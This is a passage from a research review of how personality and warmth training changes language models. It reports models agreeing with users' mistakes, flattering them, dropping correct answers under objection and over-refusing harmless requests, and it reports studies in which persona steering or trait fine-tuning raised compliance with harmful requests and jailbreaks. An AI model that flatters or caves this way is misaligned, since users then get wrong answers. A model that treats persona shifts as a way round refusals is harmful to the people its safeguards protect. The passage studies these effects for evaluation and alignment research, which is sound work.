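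The models became less accurate whether they were trained on the original answers or the warm ones. On the three test sets that both studies used for accuracy (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones. Llama and Qwen did slightly worse with the warm answers, and DeepSeek did considerably better with them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that training on long chat conversations makes a model worse at the short factual questions in the tests because the two are unlike each other.

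This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for every loss after warm training, but it is weaker against Ibrahim and colleagues, whose cold models were trained on the same kind of conversations and did not get worse. The results probably differ partly because Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which gives a small model more opportunity to drift. They also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. Ibrahim and colleagues had found little or no loss on multiple-choice questions in most of their models, so that format may miss the harm that warmth does in free conversation.

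The original answers are also an imperfect control because they came from older versions of ChatGPT, and imitating those may have made newer models worse. If the rewriting improved the answers while making them warmer, the comparison would hide some of the harm from warmth. This may have happened in mathematics, where Llama's score fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original answers but rose to 41% after training on the warm ones.

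The sycophancy results from this experiment show very little. The test had the model choose between agreeing with the user and not agreeing. The original models already chose the sycophantic option about 94% to 96% of the time, so warm training could hardly have raised the rate.

Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. When the answers in these examples were warm, no model lost more than three points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA or MedQA. But this training also did less to make the models supportive. On a counseling test, Llama's score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm training on ShareGPT, and Qwen's score fell. The side effects may have been smaller partly because the training added less warmth.

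Honesty, however, fell after warm training on the closer examples, by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. It was measured with the MASK benchmark, the source of the Disinfo questions, which also tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. All three models were more honest when trained on the same prompts with a tone suited to each task, such as firm replies to mistaken users, than when trained to be warm. The test has only 125 questions, and training on firm replies may have increased honesty directly. Still, this result is some evidence against the paper's claim that warmth is not the root cause.

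To check the effect of emotion, Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 4 points for the original Llama and 5 for the warm one, and by 4 points for the original DeepSeek and 1 for the warm one. These warm models, which had trained on the closer examples, do not show the general extra loss of accuracy with emotional users that Ibrahim and colleagues found in Llama 8B.

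Another criticism is that the automatic metric Ibrahim and colleagues used to measure warmth would be a poor guide for a developer whose goal is empathy. Shi and colleagues had people rate individual replies for empathy on a five-point scale, and used the ratings to decide which reply in each pair was more empathetic. The metric ranked the two replies the same way in only 31% of pairs. But it estimates social closeness, which isn't the same as empathy, and human raters did find Ibrahim and colleagues' models warmer.

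Together, the two studies support a fairly narrow causal claim. With light fine-tuning, Ibrahim and colleagues' warm style produced more errors than a cold version of the same content. This effect appeared in larger models than those Shi and colleagues trained. It is still unclear how much worse the warm style is than a neutral one, especially in conversations where users are sad or mistaken.

### Accuracy prompts and newer models

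Neither group fine-tuned a leading model of 2026. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy in longer conversations, covers eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it changes their behavior with prompts instead of fine-tuning. With an ordinary prompt, sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A prompt to prioritize accuracy lowered the rate for all eight models.

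The same prompt also made every model worse at responding appropriately to users' feelings, and the change was statistically significant in five. Failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in GPT-6 Astra, from 1.8% to 12.8% in Claude Fable 5.1 and from 5.5% to 41.8% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a smaller test, some models still got worse when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth. So recent models also show a link between warmth and accuracy, but here pushing for accuracy reduced appropriate warmth. This doesn't establish that warm fine-tuning would make these models less accurate.

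The effect of a prompt can also differ greatly between models. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini increasingly warm prompts, its score on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. The warmth prompt modeled on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions halved Llama 8B's score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because such a detailed prompt also led the model to reason step by step.

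### Agreeable characters

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 character descriptions, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and prompted 13 small open-weight models to play them. Each model first filled in an agreeableness questionnaire as each character. It then answered, in character, 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and invited agreement.

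In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at .87. Of the other four models, Qwen3 0.6B agreed with everything whatever its character, two showed weak negative correlations, and GPT-OSS 20B showed a moderate one of −.48. (The abstract gives a largest effect size of 2.33 standard deviations, but the largest in the paper's own tables is 1.28.)

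More surprisingly, most of the models were less sycophantic when playing a character than as an ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant but 5% of the time on average when playing a character. Agreeable characters also reduced sycophancy, though by less than disagreeable ones. A developer who compared only agreeable and disagreeable characters would miss this overall reduction.

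The study is also weak evidence about accuracy. The prompts asked for opinions, so agreeing wasn't necessarily an error, and a program classified the replies partly by keywords. Part of the correlation is close to true by definition, because the questionnaire counts avoiding conflict as agreeableness, and a character described as confrontational ought to disagree. Shah and colleagues show that a described trait affects how often most of these models agree, but not that training a model to be pleasant makes it give wrong answers.

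### Several behaviors under one name

So far "sycophancy" has meant choosing a wrong answer because the user suggested it, failing in a long conversation, and agreeing with an opinion. Two sets of experiments suggest that these are different traits, although researchers often report one sycophancy score as if they were the same.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished three behaviors. Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that repeats this shows sycophantic agreement, and a model that calls the user brilliant shows sycophantic praise. If the user correctly believes the answer is 6, a model that agrees shows genuine agreement. The researchers used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggested answer, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

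For each behavior, the researchers calculated a direction in the model's activations by subtracting averages, the same method used to produce a persona vector. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The model therefore represents both simply as agreement in its early layers, and distinguishes agreement with a true claim from agreement with a mistaken one in later layers. The direction for praise was separate from both throughout.

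Adding these directions to the activations changed the behaviors separately. In Qwen3 30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 points across layers and changed neither of the other two behaviors by more than 1.0 point on average. Praise was less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering changed it by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9. The separation was also weaker, but still visible, on harder questions from TruthfulQA.

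These experiments show that a researcher can change the behaviors separately, but fine-tuning may still change them together. Warm training data might contain both more praise and more agreement, and training on it would then increase both, even if the model represents them in different places. Still, Vennemeyer and colleagues give good reason not to assume that a model that flatters less will also correct users more.

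In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of agreement with users' mistakes: deference, where the user's question already contains a wrong answer, and capitulation, where the user objects after the model has answered correctly. They tested 13 model versions from five lines of development, ranging from pretrained models to released assistants.

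The pretrained models already deferred, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version tested gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. On questions where the model's confidence had been lowest, released assistants gave up more than half of their correct answers. If the user named a wrong alternative in that reply, the later versions switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came with the original question. A test that only places a false belief in the original question would miss most of this behavior.

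Yao and colleagues also show that the rate of changed answers mixes up two quantities. Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives to its own answer and p(b) the probability of the wrong answer that the user suggests. The model's lead is

$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(b)$$

The "push" is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong answer 30%, which is a gap of 0.69. A second model gives them 95% and 1%, which is a gap of 4.55. A push of 1 makes the first model switch but not the second, although the suggestion influenced both equally. In the experiments, training after pretraining made the gap roughly two to twenty times as large, so the assistants deferred less often but did not necessarily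 give the user's claim less weight.

This suggests another explanation for the 3.4 points of extra sycophancy in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. Warm training may have made the models give more weight to what users believe, or it may have made them less sure of correct answers, so that the same pressure from users changed more of those answers. The lower accuracy on plain questions fits the second explanation, but free-text replies marked right or wrong can't show which one is correct.

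A single score would also hide changes in opposite directions. If a developer trains the warm model to stop repeating users' mistakes, its score on false beliefs could improve while it still flatters users and abandons correct answers at the first objection. The model could also start rejecting true claims. A test of only false beliefs would reward that, because a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

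## Can one personality trait be trained without moving the others?

To look for links beyond warmth and sycophancy, researchers need a list of traits that they can train and score one at a time. Many use the Big Five from human psychology. In the most detailed test of these five, each adapter changed the trait it was trained on more than any other, but the traits did not change independently.

### Why researchers borrow the Big Five

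Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers kindness and trust, and neuroticism is the tendency to worry and become upset. Psychologists identified these dimensions by studying which descriptions of people tend to go together, and there are established questionnaires for measuring them. The dimensions are also continuous, which *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) notes lets a developer specify how strongly a model should show each trait. For example, *PsychAdapter* (2024) describes a model set to +3 on openness, −3 on extraversion and 0 (average) on the other three.

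Such a setting is easiest to achieve if the five dimensions act as independent controls. Suppose a developer has one adapter per trait. Let a be the list of five adapter strengths and Δ the resulting changes in the five trait scores. If each effect is proportional to the adapter's strength, and the effects add together, then

$$\Delta = M a$$

where the entry M_ij is the change in trait i when adapter j runs at full strength. The controls are independent if every entry off the diagonal of M is zero, so that each adapter changes only its own trait.

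A developer can work around some coupling if the adapters' effects add. In an invented example, the extraversion adapter raises extraversion by 2 and agreeableness by 0.5, while the agreeableness adapter raises agreeableness by 2 and extraversion by 0.4. Running the first at a strength of 1.05 and the second at −0.26 raises extraversion by 2 and leaves agreeableness where it was. If the effects don't add, this correction fails, and the developer has to test every combination separately.

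One reason to expect traits to move together is that the five dimensions are somewhat correlated in people. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) also analyzed how a language model represents 385 trait scales internally, and found that two components, social warmth and intellectual competence, captured much of the variation. Agreeableness and extraversion both sound socially warm, so training one might well raise the other. This evidence is indirect, though, because a model can represent friendly people as outgoing and still be able to play someone friendly and shy.

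### Training the ten adapters

*Persona Cartography*, a July 2026 paper by Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, tested the five dimensions directly. Most of its authors were at LASR Labs, an AI safety research program, and two were at the UK AI Security Institute. For each model, the researchers trained ten adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each trait, plus a control.

Each adapter had a short constitution based on the standard definition of its trait. The constitution stated in the first person that the assistant was, for example, high in extraversion, was not low in it, and did not vary on the other four dimensions. The researchers also tried much more detailed, tailored constitutions, but the simple ones worked best.

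The next step in *Persona Cartography* was direct preference optimization, using a modified version of Maiya and colleagues' recipe. The original recipe pairs a large teacher model's answer with the small student's own. These answers differ in character, but probably also in vocabulary, length, layout and other ways, and training pushes the student toward the teacher's answer in all of them. In *Persona Cartography*, the teacher wrote both answers, so most of these other differences should cancel out. The researchers found that this reduced the correlations between traits and made amplifiers and suppressors better at moving a trait in opposite directions. Some of the coupling under the older recipe therefore came from the training pairs, and a developer can remove that part by building better pairs.

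The last stage, supervised fine-tuning on the student's reflections and conversations with itself, followed the original recipe.

The six student models were Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Qwen3 and three sizes of Gemma 3, ranging from 4 to 32 billion weights. The researchers scored traits with a multiple-choice questionnaire called TRAIT and with an LLM judge they had calibrated against a human-validated panel. They ran the full set of tests only on Llama. They gave the other five models just the questionnaire and the MMLU knowledge test, so the evidence from those models is mostly about how they describe themselves.

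### Scaling, reversing and adding

All ten adapters moved their target trait in the intended direction in Llama, both in the questionnaire and in the judged text. The other traits also moved, but less.

The judge scored each trait from −4 to 4, and the original Llama already scored about 2 on openness. An adapter could therefore raise openness by at most about 2 points but lower it by as many as 6. This ceiling can also hide coupling between traits, because a trait near the top of the scale can look unaffected by an adapter that would otherwise raise it.

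*Personality Vector* (2025) had already obtained Big Five "vectors" by subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, and merged them into other models at adjustable strength. *Persona Cartography* tested how well this scaling and adding works with adapters. Across the six models, the target trait mostly kept rising or falling as the adapter's strength increased. In Llama, combining a conscientiousness suppressor with an extraversion amplifier left both targets close to where each adapter alone had put them. The other three traits changed less predictably, but the correction described above requires the adapters' effects to add up for all five.

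Reversing an adapter's sign also worked, at least in one case. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when it can't solve a problem. Over eight turns with an impossible puzzle, it produced pleas for help in capital letters and the sentence "I am tired." The neuroticism amplifier increased the frustration the model expressed, and the suppressor reduced it. The amplifier with its sign reversed had much the same effect as the suppressor, which general damage to the model would not explain.

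When the researchers combined five adapters on Llama, one per trait, MMLU scores mostly held steady until the adapters' strengths added up to about 2, an average of only 0.4 per trait. Above that total, a drop in scores became much more likely. Scores fell less in larger models.

Changing a trait can also have effects that are hard to guess from its name. For instance, lowering agreeableness made Llama more willing to follow harmful requests.

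### The control was not neutral

The control adapter was trained the same way, but with a constitution containing instructions not to vary on any of the five dimensions. It still changed how often Llama apologized needlessly almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did.

In the apology test, the user wrongly objected to Llama's answer, so the model had nothing to apologize for. The control also affected Gemma's frustration with impossible puzzles, so the problem is not limited to Llama.

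Most of the change in the amplified model could have come from the procedure, although agreeableness may also make models apologize too much. Without the control, agreeableness would have seemed to explain the whole change.

The researchers suggest that the instruction not to vary may itself lead to answers that shift the traits, since "an assistant with no strong traits" is still a character for the teacher to write. They also suggest that another part of the procedure, such as the training on self-reflections, may cause the shift. Lambert explains in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* that a constitution is an input to training, not a description of how the finished model will behave. Similarly, an instruction to stay the same doesn't guarantee that the traits won't change.

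Having both an amplifier and a suppressor gives a second estimate of the procedure's effect, one that doesn't need a neutral character. If Δ↑ and Δ↓ are the changes they cause in some behavior, and the trait acts equally strongly in both directions, then

$$\text{procedure} = \frac{\Delta_\uparrow + \Delta_\downarrow}{2}, \qquad \text{trait} = \frac{\Delta_\uparrow - \Delta_\downarrow}{2}$$

Suppose needless apologies rise by 30 points with the agreeableness amplifier and by 24 with the suppressor (invented numbers again). The procedure then accounts for 27 points (the average) and agreeableness for 3 (half the difference). If a control adapter also shows a rise of about 27, the two estimates agree. If it shows a rise of only 10, either the control's constitution has an effect of its own or the amplifier and suppressor shift agreeableness by different amounts, which a ceiling like the one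 on openness would cause.

### Are similar adapters close together in the weights?

An adapter's corrections to the model's weights can be written as one long list of numbers, which defines a direction in weight space. Two adapters that point in similar directions might also have similar side effects. If so, a developer could spot coupling between traits by comparing their adapters, without running any prompts.

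*Persona Cartography* provides some evidence that one trait can be trained without moving the others. In Llama, every adapter trained to amplify a trait had a negative cosine similarity with the adapter trained to suppress it, so the two pointed partly in opposite directions. But some adapters for different traits were fairly similar, which may mean they change some of the same behavior.

But a low similarity between two adapters is weak evidence that their effects differ. persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*, a set published on Hugging Face, contains four adapters trained on the same 450 examples with the same settings but different random seeds. Their average cosine similarity is only about 0.12. That is far higher than chance would produce between such long lists of numbers, but the four adapters are still nearly at right angles, even though they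 were trained for the same trait. Two adapters for different traits could be just as far apart and still share a side effect.

*Persona Cartography* also looked in the weights for the effect of the training procedure itself. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the ten trait adapters and the original model. The last of the ten components cleanly separated the original model from all the adapters, which suggested that it might capture the procedure's bias. But shifting the adapters along this component made them lose their traits and did not improve them.

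The separation is weak evidence of a shared bias, because ten adapters of equal length at right angles to one another would produce the same separation despite having nothing in common. In that case, the only direction that separates the original from all ten equally is their average, which is also the direction with the least variation.

It is unclear how much these directions depend on post-training. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 14 model variants from two families and found that a simple linear probe could read personality information from the pretrained models, but that this information wasn't organized into clear trait directions. Instruction tuning may organize it. In *Persona Cartography*, the Llama adapters still worked on a blend of weights only a quarter of the way from the pretrained model to the finished assistant. The results got worse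 closer to the pretrained model, though perhaps only because such models are bad at multiple-choice questions.

The team also tried the procedure on a model trained only on text from before 1930, after rewriting the constitutions in the English of that period. Only some of the adapters clearly worked. The model with a double-strength conscientiousness suppressor answered "by not going back" when asked how to resist returning to a distracting place.

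### Traits native to models

Psychologists derived the Big Five from studies of people, and language models may differ in other ways. *Persona Cartography* therefore also searched for traits by starting from a model's own behavior.

The researchers generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each. Llama 3.1 8B played the assistant, and a simulated user took one of 25 character types in one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation they put 72 questions to the model, each with two possible answers. Factor analysis then looked for a few underlying scores that would explain which answers went together. In symbols, it models the answer x_i to question i as

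$$x_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij} f_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where f_j is the conversation's score on factor j, λ_ij is how strongly question i reflects that factor, and ε_i is whatever is left over. The version they used allows the factors to correlate with one another, so it doesn't assume that the traits are independent.

They found four factors, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about what the model claims to know). The questions within each factor were reasonably consistent (Cronbach's alpha between 0.72 and 0.87). Alpha reaches 1 when all the questions measure the same thing, but it also rises with the number of questions. If each factor had 18 questions, an average correlation between questions of only about 0.13 to 0.27 would produce these values. The factors partly replicated with other models, and also when Qwen2.5 7B answered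 the questionnaire.

These factors mostly describe how one model's answers vary between conversations, whereas the Big Five describe differences between people. If a model were cautious with an anxious user and bold with a confident one, that difference would count toward a factor even though the model hadn't changed. Contreras compared 25 models and found a different list of factors. Both analyses relied on models' self-reports, and Contreras found that such reports barely matched the behavior people saw.

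*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) avoided self-reports by analyzing records of agents at work. It found six factors and checked their stability by repeating the analysis with each of 12 tasks left out in turn. One factor separates agents that state a plan from those that start executing commands without one. Another, named "absolutist", reflects heavy use of words such as "never" and "always". The six factors somewhat resemble the four from conversations, since absolute wording is roughly the opposite of epistemic caution, but the factors found clearly depend on what the researchers measure.

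The four factors were no easier to change in isolation than the Big Five traits. *Persona Cartography* trained two adapters for initiative, the factor that explained the most variation. The adapter trained to increase initiative worked as intended, while the one trained to reduce it had a weaker and less precise effect. Both lowered epistemic caution. If initiative and caution were simply linked, the two adapters should have moved caution in opposite directions, so the training procedure is the more likely cause.

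### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

A developer can set a Big Five trait without training, by prompting or steering the model. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods with fine-tuning on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The prompts contained examples of all five traits and then asked for one, the fine-tuning used a separate adapter for each trait, and the steering added a persona vector for the trait.

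The next table shows their results averaged over the five traits, as changes in percentage points from the unmodified model. The first column of numbers is the rise in the share of responses that a classifier matched to the intended trait. GAIA is a benchmark of general assistant tasks.

| | Intended trait | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompting | +69 | −7 | +8 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | +74 | −7 | −6 |
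| Gemma, steering | +39 | −26 | −7 |
| Llama, prompting | +65 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | +75 | −1 | +2 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning sets traits most strongly but reduces ability more than prompting does. The average scores support the claim about trait strength better than the claim about ability. In Gemma, fine-tuning did worse than prompting on GAIA and about the same on MMLU, while in Llama it did slightly better on both tests. The trait-strength result also calls for some caution, because the adapters' training examples came from the same collection as the test.

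Steering did the most harm. Steering Gemma along the agreeableness direction lowered its MMLU score by 45 points. Guessing gets about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so Gemma would have ended up worse than guessing if it started below 70%. It had probably stopped giving usable answers.

The researchers also measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, using only the questions that don't give enough information for an answer. Fine-tuning Llama on any of the five traits made its answers more stereotyped, by 4.7 to 16.4 points, with the largest increase for agreeableness. In Gemma, four of the five adapters lowered the bias score, but the openness adapter raised it by 22.3 points. A developer who tested only knowledge would miss these changes.

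Openness was the hardest trait to raise with every method, gaining 6 to 24 points compared with at least 50 for neuroticism. Handa and colleagues attribute this to language models being open by default, which fits the high starting score in *Persona Cartography*. They also found that the steering direction for openness overlapped with conscientiousness. They filtered the examples and added a direction that contrasts the two traits, but steering still raised openness by only 10 points. The study provides little other evidence about independence, because its main score measures whether the intended trait appeared and not what happened to the other four.

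A newer comparison by Cho and colleagues also measured how natural a model's conversation is, which can reveal a side effect that knowledge tests miss. They gave two copies of a model different random personalities, let them talk for ten turns, and asked judges which copy showed more of a given trait, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges also rated how natural the conversation was, from 0 to 100. On Llama 3 8B, LLM judges identified the right copy 77% of the time with steering and 64% with prompting, but they rated steered conversations 2.6 and prompted ones 39.4.

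Human raters identified the trait in 73% of prompted conversations and 79% of steered ones, and rated naturalness at 74 for prompting and 20 for steering. Prompting's disadvantage in trait strength was therefore much smaller than the LLM judges' scores suggested.

This affects how much weight to give an earlier result from Feng and colleagues, who reported that their steering method scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, almost the same as supervised fine-tuning at 9.61. Cho and colleagues used steering based on that work. A model can score high on personality and still produce conversation that few people would want to have.

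Cho and colleagues' own method, FATE-5, converts five target scores into a learned prompt made of numbers instead of words, and then trains an adapter to make the conversation sound natural. Human raters identified its traits 79% of the time and rated its naturalness at 68. Each conversation tested only one trait, but the questionnaires tested all five together. On two questionnaires not used in training, the measured scores missed their targets by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A model that always scored 50 would miss by about 29 if the targets were spread evenly. The questionnaire results are good evidence that a developer can set five self-descriptions separately, but weaker evidence about behavior, because the training included two other Big Five questionnaires.

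The effect of prompting can also fade over a long conversation. In *Persona Cartography*, a system prompt lowered Llama's openness at first, but over 15 turns openness drifted back toward its usual level. It stayed low throughout with the adapter and with activation capping, a method related to steering that limits how far the activations can move in one direction. Capping produced slightly less coherent text than the adapter.

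## How does character training change refusals?

Character training can make a model refuse much more or much less often. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training barely changed how often their models refused harmful requests, but fine-tuning on other traits has led some models to answer most harmful requests. Researchers have also trained personality traits into models specifically to make them refuse more harmful requests, though these models tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

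### What the tests measure

Harmful compliance and over-refusal need separate scores. The studies below mostly measure them with five sets of test requests. Some include jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | Requests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests on topics such as violence and self-harm, with or without jailbreaks | Attack success: the share that get a harmful answer |
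| StrongREJECT | 313 requests that a model should refuse | How harmful each answer is, from 0 to 1 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and unsafe ones | Refusal of the harmless requests, compliance with the unsafe ones |
| CoCoNot | Requests that a model should decline | The share it complies with |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful jailbreaks and harmless requests | Compliance with the jailbreaks, refusal of the harmless requests |

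A model can get a low harm score without refusing. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward a compliant persona, and its refusal rate on StrongREJECT requests fell from 97% to 2%. They infer that a model's persona partly controls whether an internal signal to refuse affects the answer. The steered model's average StrongREJECT harm score was only 0.07, low enough to make it look safe, even though 42% of its answers complied and another 56% were incoherent or gave away only fragments. Evaluators should therefore count broken answers separately from refusals.

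### Agreeableness and refusals

*Persona Cartography* tested its Big Five adapters on Llama 3.1 8B. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests on CoCoNot. On WildJailbreak, raising agreeableness made the model comply with fewer harmful requests, but also refuse more harmless ones.

Lowering agreeableness can make a model refuse less often because the adapters' constitutions defined agreeableness to include altruism as well as trust and compliance. If a user wants help harassing a former colleague, a less compliant model should be less likely to help, but a less altruistic model should be more likely to. Lowering agreeableness reduces both traits, and in Llama the loss of altruism apparently had the larger effect.

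The definition alone would have allowed either outcome, so the result is informative. But it doesn't show that making an assistant less eager to please makes it more dangerous. Training separate adapters for compliance and altruism could test that. The rise in over-refusal is also hard to predict from the definition. More concern for possible victims might make a model refuse more borderline requests, but more trust in users should make it refuse fewer.

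No single adapter reduced harmful compliance while keeping over-refusal low. Combining the agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers came much closer, with fewer harmful answers and little extra over-refusal. This is a bit surprising, because raising conscientiousness did little on its own. If the effects added up, over-refusal should have stayed about as high as with the agreeableness amplifier alone. The two traits may interact, or the improvement may come from the adapters' strengths, which the researchers also adjusted. Running the agreeableness amplifier alone at the strength used in the combination would help distinguish these explanations.

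### Sycophancy data and hallucination data

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, a 2026 audit, Tang, Murillo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on answers that showed either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). The training raised scores for both traits from 4–34% to 89–100%.

The effect on refusals depended heavily on the training data. HarmBench attack success was 43 to 53 percentage points higher after hallucination training than after sycophancy training: 61% versus 8% in Llama, 72% versus 20% in Qwen 7B, and 91% versus 48% in Qwen 14B. Because the audit includes no refusal scores for the original models, it is unclear how much each dataset weakened refusals.

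One possible reason is that training on hallucination data teaches a model to answer confidently when it should decline because it doesn't know the answer. That habit may carry over to harmful requests, which it should also decline.

### Adding a persona vector during training

The audit focused on preventative steering, which *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) loosely compares to a vaccine. The developer first finds the persona vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations, which pushes the model toward the trait, and then stops adding it after training. Because the vector already supplied some of the trait during training, the weights needed to change less to fit the data, so less of the trait remains.

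Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, illustrate this with a model simplified to one number. Let t be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, s its starting value, and d the amount that the training data call for. If the developer adds b during training, the weights settle at the value of t that minimizes

$$p\,(t+b-d)^2+q\,(t-s)^2$$

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the starting value. The numbers p and q set the weight of each. The solution is

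$$t=\frac{p\,(d-b)+q\,s}{p+q}$$

For example, if s = 0, d = 10, p = 3 and q = 1, ordinary training leaves a trait level of 7.5, while training with b = 4 leaves 4.5. A real network is far more complicated, but the example shows why adding a trait during training can reduce it afterward.

Tang and colleagues trained each model at 13 steering strengths, from 0 to 3. The next table compares the results at strengths 0 and 3, in percent.

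| Model and training data | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, full steering | Trait score, full steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, sycophancy | 8 | 12 | 28 |
| Qwen 7B, sycophancy | 20 | 14 | 60 |
| Qwen 14B, sycophancy | 48 | 48 | 76 |
| Llama 8B, hallucination | 61 | 22 | 95 |
| Qwen 7B, hallucination | 72 | 4 | 77 |
| Qwen 14B, hallucination | 91 | 6 | 70 |

Steering against hallucination restored refusals much more than it reduced hallucination. Most of the improvement in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. The vector may include a general tendency to answer instead of declining, which would explain this result.

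MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths for any one model and trait, and the answers stayed coherent. A developer who checked only knowledge, coherence and the target trait would have missed a change in attack success of 39 to 85 points. The change was an improvement here, but the developer would also have missed a deterioration.

The safety tests also gave conflicting results. After hallucination training with strong steering, both Qwen models scored close to zero on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, but still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of XSTest's unsafe requests. With sycophancy steering, Qwen 14B's HarmBench score was the same at the end as at the start and its StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, but its compliance with unsafe XSTest requests rose from 42% to 59%. The audit used only the unsafe part of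 XSTest, so it didn't measure whether the models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones.

Each result comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval, which matters most for the small changes. The HarmBench percentages fit a set of 159 requests. If that is the size of the set, Llama's rise from 8% to 12% would be an increase from 13 harmful answers to 19, which a different random seed might erase. Chance may also explain why Llama's attack success after hallucination training rises again at high strengths, from 14.5% at 2.25 to 22% at 3. The large drops are more convincing because each strength required its own training run and all three models show the same overall decline.

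### Less sycophancy without more refusals

The audit also didn't test random directions, so some of the recovery may have come from disturbing training in general. Wang and colleagues, who did include random directions, trained three Qwen3.5 models (2, 9 and 35 billion weights) on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones while adding a direction for sycophancy.

Training with steering reduced sycophancy but did little to increase refusals. In the largest model, sycophancy was 53.5 points lower than after the same training without steering, but the refusal rate on 296 harmful requests was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest model, sycophancy was 43 points lower, and the refusal rate was also 7.1 points lower. Steering with random directions sometimes increased refusals at least as much as steering with the sycophancy direction. A developer therefore can't assume that a less sycophantic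 model will refuse more harmful requests, or that an increase in refusals comes from the change in sycophancy.

The results were different when Wang and colleagues added a short appeal to each harmful request, such as praise for the assistant or disappointment at earlier refusals. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers reduced refusals by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. Selected versions trained with steering refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often, respectively, than versions trained without it. In the largest model, this gain was about five times the gain on the same requests without the appeal.

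This makes sense if sycophancy mainly affects how a model responds to social pressure. But the researchers describe some of these training settings as exploratory. The appeals also told the models directly not to refuse, so the models may have become better at ignoring that instruction rather than at resisting flattery.

### Personality training as safety training

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports a way to reduce harmful compliance without training on harmful requests. The method trains a model to answer "I do not agree with this statement" to each of 66 statements from personality questionnaires. The statements describe low agreeableness, low conscientiousness or low emotional stability, such as "I insult people".

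Ordinary fine-tuning on so few sentences might teach the model little beyond those sentences, so the researchers used latent adversarial training, which alternates between two steps. First, an algorithm searches for a small change to the model's activations that makes the model agree with the bad statement. Then training adjusts an adapter so that the model disagrees despite that change.

After 30 rounds, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3 8B in HarmBench was close to zero, both for plain requests and for five kinds of jailbreak. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and factuality changed little. The same settings also worked on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. After eight rounds, the success rate of attacks on Mistral fell from 79% to 33% for plain requests, and from 68–81% to 1–25% for the jailbreaks.

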